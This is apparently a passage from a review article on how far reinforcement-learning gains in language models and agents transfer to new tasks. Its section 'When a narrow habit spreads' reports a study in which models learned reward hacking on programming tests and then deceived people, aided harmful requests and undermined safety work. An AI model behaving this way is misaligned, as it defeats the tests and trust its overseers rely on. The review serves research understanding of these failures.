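Conversation scores depended on both the reward and the training questions. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4 points for models trained on maths questions and 13 for those trained on web questions. With the reward model, switching from maths to chat questions added 27 points. A verifier gives a clear solution and a muddled one the same reward if both end in the same answer, so it doesn't encourage good writing. The reward model does, but maths problems leave little room for it. More verified questions didn't help either. A model that another team had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3.

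This supports the critics to some extent, because the choice of reward limited what the model learned. However, the reward model was trained on human preferences, which are very similar to what the conversation test measures. Chat training therefore arguably used a task-specific reward too, and the right one for conversation.

Some of the improvement in every run probably came from learning to finish an answer. On another conversation test, the original model hit the length limit in about 26% of its replies, and maths training reduced this to 3%. The programming score also fell to 7.3 after one pass through the maths questions and then reached 81.1 by the fifth, which is too fast for the model to have lost and regained its knowledge of programming. Yin and colleagues think that such early scores mostly reflect how quickly a model learns the response format.

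### What the reward model already knows

In chat training, the reward model may have provided feedback on whether the model's answers were correct, so the result does not necessarily show that a model can get better at maths without such feedback. Yin and colleagues raise this possibility. People tend to prefer correct answers, so a network trained on their preferences may learn to recognise good reasoning. When their reward model scored maths answers without seeing the solutions, it produced nearly the same improvement as the verifier.

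About 4% of the chat training questions were about mathematics or statistics, and 24% were about technology and computing. The experiment therefore shows that most of the gain is possible without an explicit check of the final answer, but it doesn't show that this gain is possible without any information about correctness.

There is a further problem with Qwen models, which can improve at maths even when the reward is meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little under random rewards or got worse. The review lists three competing explanations:

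- The limit on how far each update can go may amplify habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code.
- The model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
- A strong model may improve under almost any reward, and some models outside the Qwen family have done so too.

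*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for the second explanation. It also finds that random rewards, and rewards for wrong answers, helped the Qwen model but did little for Llama or harmed it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorised problems in Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family as those Yin and colleagues used.

So the finding that the reward hardly matters for maths may partly be specific to Qwen. Yin and colleagues did not test a random reward, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the reward carrying any information. They repeated four of the runs with a Llama model. Its maths score started at 43.6 and ended between 42.6 and 47.8, but with only 500 problems, chance can easily move a score by two points. The conversation scores showed a much clearer pattern, rising from 20.8 to about 23 with a verifier and to 35.1 with chat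 questions and the reward model.

Memorisation can't explain everything, because the trained Qwen models also did better on the 2026 AIME, which took place after Qwen3's release. But training may have made good answers more frequent without teaching the model to solve new problems. When each model had 32 attempts at each of that exam's 30 problems, the original model solved 36.7% at least once, the model trained on maths 30.0% and the one trained on chat 26.7%. (One problem is worth 3.3 points. Over three years of exams, the trained models stayed slightly ahead.)

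### The same answer in a different place

A model can also appear to generalise because it has learned where to write its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice science test. The original model ended its reply by stating that the correct answer was B. After reinforcement learning on maths, the model put B in a box. Both answers were right, but a scoring program that accepts only boxed answers marked the first as wrong. Over 500 questions, the improvement was 30.6 points when scored by this program and 9.8 points when scored by one that accepts the answer in either place.

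Lyu then rescored the outputs of four pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 with the more flexible program. Across all the comparisons combined, 82% of the reported gain came from the format. The figure was still 79% when the prompt included an instruction to box the answer, and 77% when other language models read the replies instead of scoring programs.

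This is strong evidence that some reported transfer gains are much too high, though it doesn't apply equally to every result. In a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and different training, almost none of the gain came from the format. Format also mattered little on maths tests, where both the original and the trained models already used the box. Yin and colleagues found that under 2% of MATH500 answers were badly formatted even before training, so formatting probably didn't inflate the maths gains in their table much.

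### From maths to law, medicine and puzzles

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer than Yin and colleagues did. It compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 tests of maths, programming and subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the areas a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

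Individual models varied widely around the averages. One improved by 24 points outside its training area and another lost 28. Eight of the 18 did worse even in the areas they had trained on, so some of these cases are failures of training in general rather than failures to generalise. Different teams trained the models, using different methods.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, training separate copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each from maths, programming or other subjects, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training on maths also helped with programming, but training on either one lowered accuracy in law, medicine and finance. Changing the algorithm made little difference. However, a Llama model trained on maths improved by 1.4 points outside maths, compared with 6.5 points in maths.

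Hu and colleagues' explanation is that skills transfer between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. To test this, they had one language model solve 1,470 problems and another label each step as planning, setting up, checking and so on. The mix of steps was most similar for maths and programming. However, the copy trained on law, medicine and similar subjects got better at maths and worse at those subjects. Similarity can't explain this, because the training problems should resemble other problems in the same subjects more than they resemble maths. Hu and colleagues think these subjects differ too much from one another to count as a single area.

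The two studies probably got conflicting results partly because they started from different kinds of model. Yin and colleagues used a model fresh from pretraining, which could gain a lot just by learning to answer questions properly. Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, so reinforcement learning could add less general skill.

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the strongest transfer between narrow tasks. Its software contains more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, so a model never runs out of new examples. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on one category of puzzle and tested them on others.

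| Tested on | Before training | After algorithm puzzles | After algebra | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% | – | 45.6% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 45.2% | 46.1% | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% | – | 6.8% |
| Abstract visual patterns (ARC) | 6.5% | – | 4.2% | 4.3% |

These are big improvements from training on a single kind of task, but the same training slightly reduced scores on ARC, a test of finding the rule behind patterns of coloured squares. Some of the gain may again come from format, because the training reward included a bonus for properly formatted answers, which models quickly learned to produce. Results on established maths tests also varied by model. After training on maths puzzles, Qwen gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and Llama gained 1.1.

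### Agents that train in one environment

Language models increasingly work as agents, taking many actions in a row. Two studies from 2026 trained such agents in one text-based environment and tested them in others.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used five environments: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

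| Training environment | Score there, before and after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 → 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 → 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 → 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 → 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 → 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the agents gained 41 points in the environments where they trained and 3 points in others. They generalised far better between tasks within an environment. For example, training only on easy shopping tasks raised success on hard ones from 17% to 78%.

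Training on SearchQA raised the agent's WebShop score from 29 to 47, apparently because the agent learned to write better search queries. Training on BabyAI cut the score from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. The agent had learned a shortcut, much as the Pong agents did with the opponent's paddle. The type of reward doesn't predict which agents transfer well, since WebShop and BabyAI both gave dense rewards, but training on WebShop improved performance in other environments while training on BabyAI reduced it.

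Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment usually made a Llama agent worse in others. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory called SciWorld. These are the success rates of agents that had first learned from some example attempts:

| Training environment | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
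|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 points | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | +28.7 points | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | +35.7 points | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | +20.2 points | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

Every agent's performance fell in every environment it hadn't trained in. Differences in reward can't explain why some agents' performance fell more than others', at least among those trained in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, because all three environments gave 10 for success and 0 for failure, with a small penalty for invalid actions.

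The two studies used different models, and Liu and colleagues' agents had already practised in some of the test environments, so they had more to forget. Neither study found gains in other environments close to those in the environments where the agents were trained.

### What makes an environment worth training in

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environments that might explain the differences. Agents trained in Sokoban and SciWorld kept more of their other abilities than agents trained in ALFWorld, although ALFWorld is realistic and Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. The researchers point to two features, how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task needs. They measured the first in characters, with about 3,100 in Sokoban and 1,600 in ALFWorld. They measured the second by the number of steps an agent takes, counting each failure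 as 50 steps.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across four environments is weak evidence, and the difference in planning was small (44 steps in Sokoban and 42 in ALFWorld). So they tested the effect of the amount of information directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as a wall being blue or a monitor showing a shopping page, without changing the task or the reward.

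In all six comparisons, agents trained this way had higher average success in unfamiliar environments, by 1 to 5 percentage points, but they still did worse there than they had before reinforcement learning. The experiment is small, but it changes only the environment and suggests that practice at ignoring irrelevant information carries over to other tasks.

Step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect in some cases. Agents trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks if they had trained to write out their reasoning before each action, and in 1.0% if they had not. Both kinds of agent did well in ALFWorld itself, so testing only there would not have revealed the second group's poor performance on WebShop.

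### Thousands of synthetic environments

Most recent work follows the first of Patel's two options. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents need practice under many different sets of rules, and that neither more recordings nor more tasks within one world can replace this. Procgen's results support the same view. Building environments for language agents by hand is slow, but language models can now do much of the building.

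Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, describe a system that built 1,000 environments, such as shops, travel sites and banking services:

1. A language model describes an application and ten tasks that its users might want done.
2. It designs a database for the application and fills it with sample records.
3. It writes the tools through which an agent can read and change the database, about 35 per environment.
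4. It writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. Another language model uses this comparison, along with a record of what the agent did, to judge whether the task is complete.

The system runs the code at each stage and sends any errors back to the language model to correct. The environments cost about $57 per 100. Wang and colleagues didn't design them around any benchmark, which avoids the problem Sutskever described. They report that agents trained only in these environments generalised well to three outside benchmarks.

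In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978. The largest increases came between 10 and 500 environments, and later additions helped less. On a web-search test, the score rose from 7% to 47%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a similar trend in a project with 400 environments that became harder as the model improved.

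Every task in *Agent World Model* has its own reward function, so agents train on about 10,000 task-specific rewards. If such rewards were enough to make a model narrow, this training should have failed. The results don't show whether the variety of environments or the variety of goals matters more, because each new environment brings new tasks, as in XLand. They also don't show that agents learn more from each environment than before, which was Patel's second option.

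### When a narrow habit spreads

Sometimes too much of what a model learns in narrow training carries over to other situations, although critics usually worry that too little does. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, studies models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The models received the reward by passing the automatic tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, a form of specification gaming.

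As the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. They were more willing to deceive people and cooperate with harmful requests, and they sometimes undermined work on AI safety. Rewarding a very narrow behaviour had led to much wider misbehaviour that was never rewarded.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The tasks and rewards were the same, so the difference came from how the instructions presented cheating. A plausible interpretation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns something general about what kind of system it is, while a model that has permission learns only how to cheat on programming tasks.

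The experiment made cheating more likely because the researchers gave the models information about possible cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them. It is still a clear counterexample to the assumption that narrow rewards have narrow effects.

### Broader ability and what it can't reveal

Models have become much better at varied, realistic work since Sutskever's interview. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

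This is strong evidence against the view that models trained with reinforcement learning must stay confined to a few tasks. It doesn't reveal how they became more capable. Suppose that freelance work consists of 100 equally common kinds of project, and that an early model trained on 20 of them. It completes 90% of projects of those kinds and 5% of the rest, for an overall score of 22%. Two later models could both reach about 41%:

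| Model | Kinds it trained on | Success on those | Success on the rest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 20 | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Later model with wider training | 45 | 85% | 5% | 41% |
| Later model with better transfer | 20 | 90% | 29% | 41% |

The model with wider training, which follows Patel's first option, is no better at unfamiliar work than the early model. In his second option, the model with better transfer learned more from the same training. A customer who needs one of the 45 kinds of project may not care which model they have, but the difference matters a great deal for work that the developers didn't think to include in training.

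Outsiders can't fill in this table for real models, because they don't know everything the models trained on. Pretraining, larger networks and better tools may have contributed too. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model, one of them without any environment that resembles, say, video editing, and comparing the two on video-editing projects.
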